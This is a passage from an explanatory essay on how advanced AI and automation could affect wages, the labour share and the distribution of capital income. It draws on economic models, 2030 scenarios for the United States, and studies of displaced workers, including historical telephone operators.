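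Korinek and Suh then vary their assumptions. If production also requires a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stalls and wages do worse. If AI speeds up research, all incomes rise, including wages. Wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest or judge, for people. Slowing automation would help workers a good deal, but the loss of output would grow over time. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while most workers' labor loses its value.

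Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on so-so automation, studies the same limit in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The paper assumes that AGI can do all useful work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. He suggests energy, food, science and defence as likely bottlenecks, and lists arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as supplementary.

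Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Restrepo argues that because the number of people is fixed, a bottleneck left entirely to them would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth using compute to do that work. He accepts that people would still find work, as the principle of comparative advantage implies. By the same principle, two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

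A person's wage then depends on how much compute it would take to replace them. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $6 of compute to reproduce, no employer will pay an accountant more than $6 an hour. Wages stay above zero because compute costs money and a person who works saves some of it. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because machines would take it over if its pay rose above the cost of doing it with compute.

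Because wages stop growing while compute keeps growing, the labour share tends towards zero. Restrepo roughly estimates that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain between 10^15 and 10^18, and that computers could reach 10^54 in the long run. By these figures, compute would have to grow at least several thousandfold to match several billion brains. The labour share could fall sooner if AI needs less computing power than a brain to do the same job, as calculators do for arithmetic.

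A labour share near zero does not have to mean workers are poorer than before. Restrepo shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, earning their old wages. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its people and machines, so the move can't increase total output. The workers must therefore have been producing at least as much outside the zone.

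The proof assumes that workers need nothing scarce except their own skill and compute. But farmers need land, and in the zone they would have to outbid the owners of AI for it. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and the returns on such resources would still rise. Even so, a worker who owns no land could end up worse off. His result also compares wages with their level before AGI, not with the level they might have reached without AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, much of workers' pay before full automation comes from labor being scarce relative to capital, and full automation removes that advantage.

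The path to the limit matters to displaced workers as much as the limit does. If compute is the constraint, firms automate each task only when they can spare the computing power, and total wages grow smoothly, though wages for particular skills decline at times. If better software is the constraint, a firm may automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated then earn large wage premiums, and lose them suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated. Restrepo calls this path jagged and would expect inequality to rise sharply along it.

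### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues estimate the effects of AI on the United States economy up to 2030. Their model assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers, and that it can't do the work of everyone else, such as electricians and cooks. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs can look for work in the other group, but they are at a disadvantage there because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Cognitive pay adjusts slowly. Each year it closes about half of the gap between its current level and the level at which everyone would be employed.

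The scenarios begin from the same estimates for mid-2026 and then diverge, mostly after 2027.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
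| New tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | none |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the country's work that involves AI, which is 4, 12 and 30 percent. The results below show output, wages and incomes relative to the no-AI path.

| Results for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
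| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the country's output is about a third higher than it would have been, but labour's share of it is a quarter lower, so workers together earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. Virtually all the extra output becomes capital income. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but it counts only people with jobs, and there are fewer of them because nearly 12 percent are out of work.

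Total pay is flat, but a large share of it shifts between workers. The cognitive occupations' combined pay is 31 percent below the no-AI path, and the other occupations gain nearly as much as the cognitive ones lose. Electricians and carers do well because AI makes everything around them cheaper and more plentiful, while their own tasks remain bottlenecks. That would change if robots could do the physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

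How the loss divides between pay and jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages were perfectly flexible, they would fall 42 percent below the no-AI path and cognitive unemployment would be 2.6 percent. If wages hardly moved, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but cognitive unemployment would be 24 percent.

How easily the capital stock can grow matters even more. The main results assume that it grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would produce, but defend it by arguing that investors around the world finance computing equipment and can build it in a year or two. If the response is only 1 percent, the extreme scenario has output 21 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage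 9 percent below it, which is also below today's wage. The labour share falls to 41 percent. If capital were available without limit at the old price, output would be 43 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage 30 percent above it.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say the data can't yet rule out any of them. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who gave usable replies to every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with output 8.6 percent above the no-AI path. This result reflects public opinion and doesn't make the scenario more likely.

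Their list of omissions is long, and accounting for several of them would make the results worse for displaced workers. In the model, workers who move to a new occupation immediately earn its full wage, and laid-off workers who spend less do not cause further layoffs. Other omissions could make growth faster, since AI research in the model does little to improve AI itself. The estimate of how much work AI already affects uses data from late 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. Anthropic reports that economists who reviewed a draft disagreed with it in different directions. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario already understated what the data show. The paper comes from Anthropic's own institute, so the earlier caution about AI companies' forecasts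 applies to it too.

### Engels' pause

During the British industrial revolution, output grew faster than wages for decades. In a 2009 article, the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900 wages grew faster, rising by 123 percent while output per worker rose by 90 percent. Allen named the earlier period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers near its end, in 1845.

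Allen's explanation resembles the scarce-capital run of the 2026 model. The new machines and factories raised the demand for capital faster than people saved, so capital was scarce and profits took a growing part of national income. Wealthy people then saved much of their profits, and once investment caught up with the technology, wages rose too. On this account, the pause ended because capital accumulated and there was still plenty of work that only people could do. AGI would remove the second condition.

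The dispute over the pause is partly about the data. Allen relied on Charles Feinstein's estimates of real wages, which grow slowly. Gregory Clark, using different pay and price data, found that wages rose sooner and faster, and Allen has defended Feinstein's figures against Clark's. Technology was also not the only influence on wages. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and its population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which would have held wages down even without new machines.

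Nicholas Crafts raised a more fundamental objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). He agreed that output per worker grew faster than real wages, but found that labour's share of income changed little. Real wages lagged because the goods workers bought, above all food, became more expensive relative to what the country produced. If Crafts is right, employers did not keep a growing share of output, and the period is a poor precedent for automation that shifts income away from labour. Either way, Allen and Crafts agree that workers' living standards lagged behind output for decades, longer than many of those workers lived.

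## Finding out who receives the rest of the income

In the extreme scenario for 2030, almost all the extra output becomes capital income, which could be an AI company's profits, the rent on a cornfield or the dividends paid to a teacher's pension fund. Competition may turn some of the gain from automation into lower prices instead of capital income.

| Possible receiver | How the income reaches them | Evidence that they are gaining |
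|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital in general | Profits, dividends and interest | The capital share and the return on each dollar invested rise in most industries |
| AI developers | Fees above the cost of providing AI | Profits stay high after rivals have had time to catch up |
| Owners of land, energy sites and minerals | Rents and resource prices | Rents and resource prices grow faster than output |
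| Consumers | Lower prices | Prices fall about as fast as costs, and profit margins stay flat |
| People in other countries | Fees and dividends paid abroad | A country pays foreign AI suppliers and shareholders a growing part of its income |

Other workers can gain too, as electricians and carers do in the extreme scenario. One person can belong to several of these groups. The record profit margins of mid-2026 should be interpreted with care because they came with a productivity gain that Daco did not attribute to AI.

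### The innovator's surplus and factor prices

Korinek and Stiglitz identify two ways an invention makes incomes more unequal, one of which is the surplus that innovators earn. Any number of firms can use a piece of software at once, but its inventor can often keep others out with a patent or a trade secret and charge for access. Part of the charge repays the cost of inventing. The rest is rent, meaning income above what is needed to bring a good or service into use. Rents last if few people have the skills to compete, or if rivals stay out because they expect an established firm to cut its prices as soon as they enter. If many equally able innovators compete, on average they will only cover their costs, though a few will make fortunes and most will earn little.

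The other channel is a change in factor prices, the amounts people receive for their labour, equipment or land. These changes affect people who had nothing to do with the invention. Suppose a country's output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is buildings and equipment and L is the work of people and of machines that can replace them. With 100 units of each, and people doing all the work, output is 100. Workers receive 60 and the owners of buildings and equipment receive 40.

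Now suppose someone adds one machine that does exactly what one worker does. Output rises by about 0.60, and the machine's owner receives all of the increase. Workers' pay falls by 0.24 because labour is less scarce, and the owners of buildings and equipment gain the same 0.24 because what they own is scarcer relative to labour. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that this loss and gain are always equal for a small addition of machines. The owners of buildings and equipment did nothing to earn their gain, which makes it a natural thing to tax.

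### Gains go to whatever stays scarce

Over a longer period, people can build more of some inputs but not others. The next table shows the same country with 900 machines added to its 100 workers. In one case, investors also increase buildings and equipment tenfold. In the other, the remaining input is land, which is fixed in supply.

| | Output | Income of the 100 workers | Income of machine owners | Income of owners of the other input |
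|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 900 machines, other input grows tenfold | 1,000 | 60 | 540 | 400 |
| 900 machines, other input fixed | 398 | 24 | 215 | 159 |

If the supply of everything except people can grow, workers end up with 6 percent of the country's income but the same pay as before. They would still be worse off than without AI if their wages would otherwise have grown. If land is fixed, their pay falls by 60 percent and landowners' income quadruples. Machine owners receive more than landowners in total, but as long as anyone can build another machine, competition holds their income to roughly what the machines cost to build, run and finance, and the rent goes to landowners. This is Korinek and Stiglitz's long-run result that growth is eventually limited by whatever people can't reproduce, and the owners of that resource receive the gains.

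Workers can also lose as consumers. Even if their wages still buy as many manufactured goods, richer people may outbid them for homes near the centre of a city, leaving them with long commutes.

The economy is a long way from this limit. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts natural resources' share of world income at about 5 percent, excluding most of the value of urban land, and finds few signs that it is rising. Gulf states already attract data centres because they have oil, but if resource owners were about to take most of the gains from AI, their share of income should be rising.

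### Automation and the return on wealth

Workers kept their pay in the middle row of that table because investors supplied ten times as much capital without asking for a higher return. Caselli and Manning's result on the average wage also assumes that investors will supply more capital at the same return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, think this assumption is too extreme. In their model, automation raises the demand for capital, which raises the return on wealth. Families sometimes lose or spend all their wealth and have to start again, so wealth doesn't build up fast enough to bring the return back down to its old level.

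In the basic model of Moll and colleagues, the gap between the return on wealth and the rate at which savers discount the future is p × σ × α. Here p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time (it is not the sigma used for tasks), and α is the capital share after depreciation. With invented values of 4 percent for p and 2 for σ, a rise in the capital share from 20 to 30 percent would widen the gap from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points a year. Fortunes then grow faster before they are lost, and wealth becomes more concentrated. Moll and colleagues find that this matters much more for inequality than the more familiar effect, which is that a larger capital share favours people who already own capital.

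Interest rates on government bonds have fallen since 1980, which seems to contradict the theory. Moll and colleagues answer that wealthy people mostly hold riskier assets, and they estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points over the period. They then simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980. Real wages fall at the bottom and in the middle, and their measure of inequality at the top rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the increase that Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated from American data. This means that the richest 1 percent's share of the income of the richest tenth rises from roughly 35 to 45 percent. The simulation attributes the whole fall in the labour share to automation, so three-quarters is closer to an upper estimate if trade or monopoly also contributed to that fall.

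### When capital can replace labour

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

Their reason is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. If capital per worker doubles and the return on capital, relative to wages, falls by more than half, capital's share of income shrinks and wages gain. This happens when the elasticity is below 1, and it has kept capital accumulation from reinforcing itself. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that the elasticity is low in the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly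 looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck.

Once robots and computers can do every job, new machines no longer need people to run them, so machines can multiply without their return collapsing. The elasticity rises above 1, and the capital share approaches 100 percent. Incomes are then as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well over 0.9.

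The figure for shares matters more, they argue, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does nothing to help build robots. The most they would expect from equal saving and equal returns is that inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95. (The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.)

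But families save at different rates and earn different returns. If two families have the same fortune and both earn 10 percent a year, but one spends enough that its fortune grows by 4 percent a year while the other's grows by 8, the second family will be 6.6 times as rich after 50 years. With almost no wages available, the first could not catch up by working. Large investors can also buy shares in private companies that small savers can't, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel conclude that without a steep tax on capital, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest" at the transition, or to their heirs. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to bring in equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive.

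Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high even under full automation. Whether a displaced worker would still be harmed by receiving a share of the country's income close to zero depends on how much it matters to be able to outbid others for land or have a say in politics.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but distinguishes a rise to 70 or 80 percent from a rise to 100. Capital can swamp labour income completely only if it keeps growing forever, so investors must always find another machine worth buying. Their return has to cover their impatience, perhaps 3 percent a year, plus depreciation. Rapid progress speeds up depreciation because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year, investment must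 return 33 percent a year, however much wealth has already accumulated. If returns ever fall below that, capital stops growing and labour keeps a share.

This is a good reason to doubt that capital's share would reach 100 percent. It is less comforting for displaced workers, because even an 80 percent share would leave most people with a small part of national income unless ownership changed. Obsolescence also has an offsetting benefit. Chips lose value partly because new ones do the same work for less money, so the same savings buy more computing.

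Albrecht also says that labour would be worthless if machines could replace it perfectly. That doesn't follow, since workers in the invented country with 80 machines still earned a wage after machines could do every task. Labour's share would shrink because of the growing number of machines. Albrecht's other main point, that a tax on capital could lower wages, matters for the choice of taxes.

Another reply is that people will still want some things from other people. Trammell examines it himself in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his example, each person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1. If L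 stays at 1 while K grows, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The share rises because additional machine-made goods add less and less satisfaction, while human work remains scarce.

Trammell doubts that people will come to spend most of their money on human work. Beaches and patented goods are scarce too, and would compete for the same money. Demand for armies and lawsuits may never be satisfied, since each side wants more than the other. A concert also takes up an evening, and people give up more by attending as the machine-made alternatives become more enjoyable. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 percent of American output, and wages in those industries less than 0.6 percent. Even if most spending did go to human work, a few stars might receive most of it, which would do little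 to help most displaced workers.

### Who owns the capital now

Many Americans own some capital. In April 2026, 58 percent of adults told Gallup that they owned stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, according to a Motley Fool summary carried by the radio station KBEW 98 Country. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 61 percent had a retirement account and 37 percent held stocks, bonds or funds outside one.

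Most households own little wealth. The richest tenth hold 88 percent of the stocks that households own outside retirement accounts (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*). Only 19 percent of families owned individual stocks directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*). The top 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of household wealth, the most since Federal Reserve records began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3 percent (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

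A worker who owns enough shares can gain from the automation that ends their job. Suppose automation raises the yearly earnings on shares from 5 to 8 percent of their previous value. Someone who loses a $50,000 job and finds one at $40,000 would need about $333,000 in shares to break even, and someone who never worked again would need almost $1.7 million. A holding of $30,000 would bring in an extra $900 a year.

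Age makes a large difference to who receives this income. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) attributes the oldest families' greater wealth largely to stock gains, while the youngest families' wealth fell over the previous three years. A 60-year-old with a large retirement account might do quite well from automation, while a 25-year-old in the same office would have little to make up for the lost wages. Someone who starts saving after share prices have risen buys at prices that already reflect the expected profits. A traditional pension with a fixed payment passes none of the gain to the retiree.

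Shares are also a risky form of insurance. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, more than at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. If the AI boom disappointed investors, a worker could lose their job and much of their savings in the same year.

### Whether AI developers keep their profits

In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Alvin Wang Graylin (2026) argues that competition will keep AI developers from collecting much of what firms save on wages. Graylin, a technology investor and researcher, says he benefits from the AI boom himself. He expects cheap models that anyone can download to be good enough for most work, so prices will fall and the savings will pass to the firms that use AI and then to their customers. He compares the AI companies to Cisco, which sold equipment for the early internet.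 Cisco's revenue kept growing, but its shares fell by more than 86 percent after March 2000 and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

Cisco's fall shows that investors had paid too much for its future profits, not that rivals competed those profits away. Railways are a better precedent. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, and they think this usually happens with new technologies. But by Graylin's own account, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026. He attributes this to a rush to try new tools, which he expects to fade. Revenue is not profit, so a better test would be whether AI companies still earn high margins once customers can easily switch.

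In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) identify several ways a few suppliers could keep their power. Training models is expensive, which favours large firms, and one company, Nvidia, dominates advanced chips. Established firms also control much of the data and many of the products, such as phones and office software, through which people use AI.

How much a sole supplier could charge depends on the pay of the workers it displaces. In the earlier example, a paralegal's contract review cost $15. Suppose displacement cuts paralegals' pay by a third, so a review by a person costs $10. A sole supplier whose software costs $1 a review to run can then charge just under $10, because at $10 law firms would go back to hiring people. Competition among several suppliers would push the price towards $1. Paralegals lose the work in both cases, but contract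 review becomes very cheap only if suppliers compete.

Athey and Scott Morton describe a "double harm" to displaced workers. When AI becomes available at a low price, firms in one industry stop hiring less skilled workers, who crowd into the rest of the economy and push down their own pay. If the supplier then raises its price a little, firms don't rehire them, because AI is still cheaper than people. But the industry's products become more expensive, so the displaced workers also lose as customers. Athey and Scott Morton find this most likely when skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the rest of the economy. Suppliers can also charge firms for both access and use, and if a government capped one fee, the supplier would raise the other.

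Jackson and Kanik find a better outcome for displaced workers. In their model firms replace workers gradually, so a monopolist's high price slows the replacement, and the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall by less. The economy also produces less, so there is less to share. Which result holds depends on whether firms switch to AI all at once and whether the monopolist's profits stay in the country. Evidence that firms rehire people when AI becomes more expensive would support Jackson and Kanik. An AI company that wanted to protect low-paid workers might charge more than the most profitable price for a while, as Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate, though one that cared about overall welfare should charge close to cost.

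If competition passes the savings on as lower prices, people who spend more gain more. Graylin cites an estimate that the top tenth of American earners account for over 49 percent of consumer spending. A 10 percent fall in all prices would save a household that spends $30,000 a year about $3,000, far less than a full-time wage. Displaced workers would also gain little from cheap software and legal advice if they spent most of their money on rent and food.

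People in countries that import AI might lose more. Athey and Scott Morton's model treats AI as an import, so the fees leave the country along with part of the productivity gain. A country that sells call-centre work to foreign firms could also lose those customers. Open models that local companies could run themselves would strengthen an importing country's bargaining position, because a foreign supplier could then charge little more than the cost of running those models instead.

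## Measuring what displaced workers lose in pay

A displaced worker with $30,000 in shares might gain $900 a year from automation. Whether that makes up for much depends on how much pay the worker lost. Asking people what they earned before they lost the job and what they earn now usually gives an estimate of the loss that is much too small.

### Leavers and stayers

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) uses tax records of the quarterly earnings of one in twenty Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986. It studies people who had been with the same firm for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986, when the firm's workforce was at least 30 percent below its 1970s peak. Most people who leave a firm that has shrunk this much have lost their jobs through no fault of their own. The comparison group is long-serving workers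 who stayed with one employer throughout. The table covers workers who lost their jobs in the last three months of 1981.

| Average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars | Displaced in late 1981 | Stayed with one employer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | 21,868 | 24,672 | 2,804 |
| 1981 | 20,258 | 25,200 | 4,942 |
| 1982 | 15,669 | 24,748 | 9,079 |
| 1986 | 19,759 | 27,767 | 8,008 |

The displaced workers already earned $2,804 a year less than the stayers in the 1970s, so losing a job can't explain that part of the gap. By 1986 the gap was $8,008. The increase, about $5,200 a year, is the estimated loss. Comparing only the displaced workers' own pay in 1981 and 1986 would have shown a fall of just $499.

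Simply comparing pay before and after a layoff understates the loss, partly because pay starts falling before the layoff, as a struggling firm cuts overtime and sends people home for weeks at a time. The comparison also ignores the raises that displaced workers would probably have had. Counting those raises applies the reasoning behind the no-AI path to individual workers. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), an earlier version of the study, reports that its estimate would have been nearly 50 percent smaller with only one year of earnings from before the layoff.

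All 6,435 displaced workers in the 1993 study earned, on average, 40 percent less than expected in the first year and still 27 percent less in the fifth. Their earnings barely recovered after the third year. Unemployment accounted for at most a quarter of the total loss, and the rest came from lower pay in new jobs. If the losses lasted until retirement, they would be worth about $80,000 in 1987 dollars, more than three years' pay.

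Losses varied a lot by industry and place. After five years, workers from steel and other primary metals were 40 percent below their expected pay, while workers from finance, insurance and property were only 3.5 percent below theirs. Factory workers who found another factory job lost 17 to 19 percent, and those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. Workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, in the middle of a slump, did much worse than those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985, who still lost 19 percent.

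Jacobson and colleagues suggest several reasons why a new job pays less. Some skills are useful only to one employer. Some firms pay more than the going rate, perhaps because of a union. Others pay workers less than their work is worth when they are young and more when they are older, so a worker who leaves at 45 has accepted the low pay but misses the higher pay. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, followed workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Their earnings fell mainly because their hourly wages dropped and then recovered slowly. Losing an employer that paid above the going rate explained only 17 percent of the losses.

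The Pennsylvania estimate could be too low or too high. Jacobson and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the leavers because they never again had earnings in the state's records. Some had moved away or become self-employed, but others were out of work, and keeping the whole group would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points. The estimate could be too high because the stayers all kept their jobs until at least 1986, so comparing leavers with them amounts to assuming that the displaced workers would otherwise have had perfectly secure jobs. The estimate also covers only long-serving workers, who made up about 18 percent of Americans displaced in those years.

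### Losing a job in good times and bad

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) makes a similar comparison for the whole United States, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It covers men aged 50 or under who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after three or more years at a firm with at least 50 employees.

| Earnings loss, as a share of earlier pay | Displaced in an expansion | Displaced in a recession |
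|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 39% |
| Ten to twenty years later | about 10% | 15–20% |

They then added up 20 years of losses, counting each later year for 5 percent less than the one before. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost 1.4 years of pay, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 percent. For a man earning $50,000 a year, those losses come to $70,000 and $140,000.

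How much pay a displaced worker loses depends heavily on how many other people are looking for work at the time. A fast wave of automation would put many people with similar skills on the market at once. Unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030 reaches 11.9 percent, higher than in any year that Davis and von Wachter studied, so losses might be larger than those they found. But recessions end, and nobody knows whether a wave of automation would follow the same pattern.

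Davis and von Wachter also tested whether standard models of job search could produce losses this large. The best model produced less than a quarter of the actual loss, mostly because workers in the models regain their old pay too easily. Korinek and colleagues' model has the same weakness, so its scenarios probably understate individual losses.

American employers laid off about 7 percent of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many of these people, perhaps most, suffered little financial harm. The large losses fall on people who had worked for the same employer for years.

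### Lost pay and earlier death

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania records for men to death records up to 2006. In the year after losing a long-held job, men died at a rate 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. If 4 in every 1,000 men of their age would ordinarily die in a year, 6 to 8 in every 1,000 displaced men would. The effect shrank quickly, but 20 years later their death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher than expected. If that continued for life, a man displaced at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 fewer years. Men close to retirement showed little effect.

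Firms might lay off their sickest workers first, which would produce the same pattern even if job loss harmed no one. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, including the workers who kept their jobs, so that a firm's choice of whom to dismiss could not affect the comparison. The results were consistent with those from comparing individuals.

Workers with larger earnings losses also had larger increases in mortality. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that lower average pay could account for 50 to 75 percent of the long-run increase, but they do not claim that the lost income itself caused the deaths. In Europe, researchers found higher death rates among displaced workers in Sweden and Norway but not in Finland. European workers often have health insurance that does not depend on a job, and they usually lose less pay than Americans when displaced. Compensating American workers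 only for lost pay would therefore leave out some of their losses, even before counting the other things a job provides.

### Losses from technology

People in these studies lost their jobs for many reasons, including recessions, imports and bad management. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, tried to isolate the effect of technology. They used online job advertisements to measure how much employers' demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, then looked at the pay of people who had lost jobs in those occupations. They found that pay fell most for people from the occupations where this demand had grown most, largely because those workers switched to a different occupation.

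A bookkeeper who loses her job may find that bookkeeping jobs now require software she has never used, so she takes a lower-paid job that still uses her old skills. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to this kind of change in the skills jobs require. Some employers may have asked for more skills after 2008 simply because they had plenty of applicants, in which case the figure is too high.

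In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of major patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They treated a patent as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks and labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones. They then followed individual Americans' earnings from 1978 to 2016.

Workers who were more exposed to labour-saving patents than 90 percent of others earned 2.2 to 2.9 percent less over the next five years than workers with typical exposure. The Great Recession, by comparison, cut average five-year earnings growth by about 5 percentage points. The loss from patent exposure was similar for office and factory workers, for young and old, and for people with and without degrees. The average loss looks small because it includes everyone exposed, most of whom kept their jobs. Over half of the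 loss came from exposed workers' greater chance of changing employer and taking a large pay cut.

Augmentation hurt some workers too. Over ten years, high exposure to labour-augmenting patents raised an occupation's total wages by about 9 percent, mostly because employers hired more people. But workers already in the occupation lost 1 to 1.7 percent of their pay over five years, and the older and better-paid among them lost most. Newcomers earned 2.4 to 4.1 percent more than similar existing workers had earned before, although this estimate comes from a small matched sample. Existing workers can lose pay even as their occupation's total wages rise if only newcomers know the new way of doing the job. Kogan and colleagues also found that both kinds of technology raised the pay of other workers in the same industry whose own tasks were unaffected.

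### The telephone operators

In 1920, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Over the next 20 years, its companies replaced most local operators in over half of the network with mechanical switches. Cities of under 100,000 people typically changed over all at once. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the different changeover dates to compare cities that had dial telephones with cities that did not yet have them.

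The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. These jobs made up about 2 percent of employment for young, white, American-born women, but turnover was high, so the change may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of a generation at its worst. Later generations were no less likely to have jobs, and more of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants. According to a brief on the research from the Cato Institute (2021), a Washington think tank, women aged 19 to 22 found work at similar pay, while girls aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paying jobs.

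Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace women who were already operators from one census to the next, because many had married and changed their names. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances who lived nearby. In cities that kept the old system, operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be operators ten years later. In cities that changed over, they were about 16 points more likely. For operators over 25, the gap was about 40 points in cities that kept the old system and 26 in cities that changed over.

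Few displaced telephone operators moved into other jobs at the telephone companies. Some, especially the older ones, stopped working, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. The Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 worked in other industries, though many had spent time unemployed and then earned less. The long-run effects would have been larger if fewer women had left paid work anyway as they got older.

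Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for why later generations did so well. They found that businesses that had never employed secretaries began to hire them, apparently because capable young women were available. Dial telephones did not raise productivity enough to explain the result, and wages in the replacement jobs did not fall noticeably. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had cut demand.

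### Towns that competed with China

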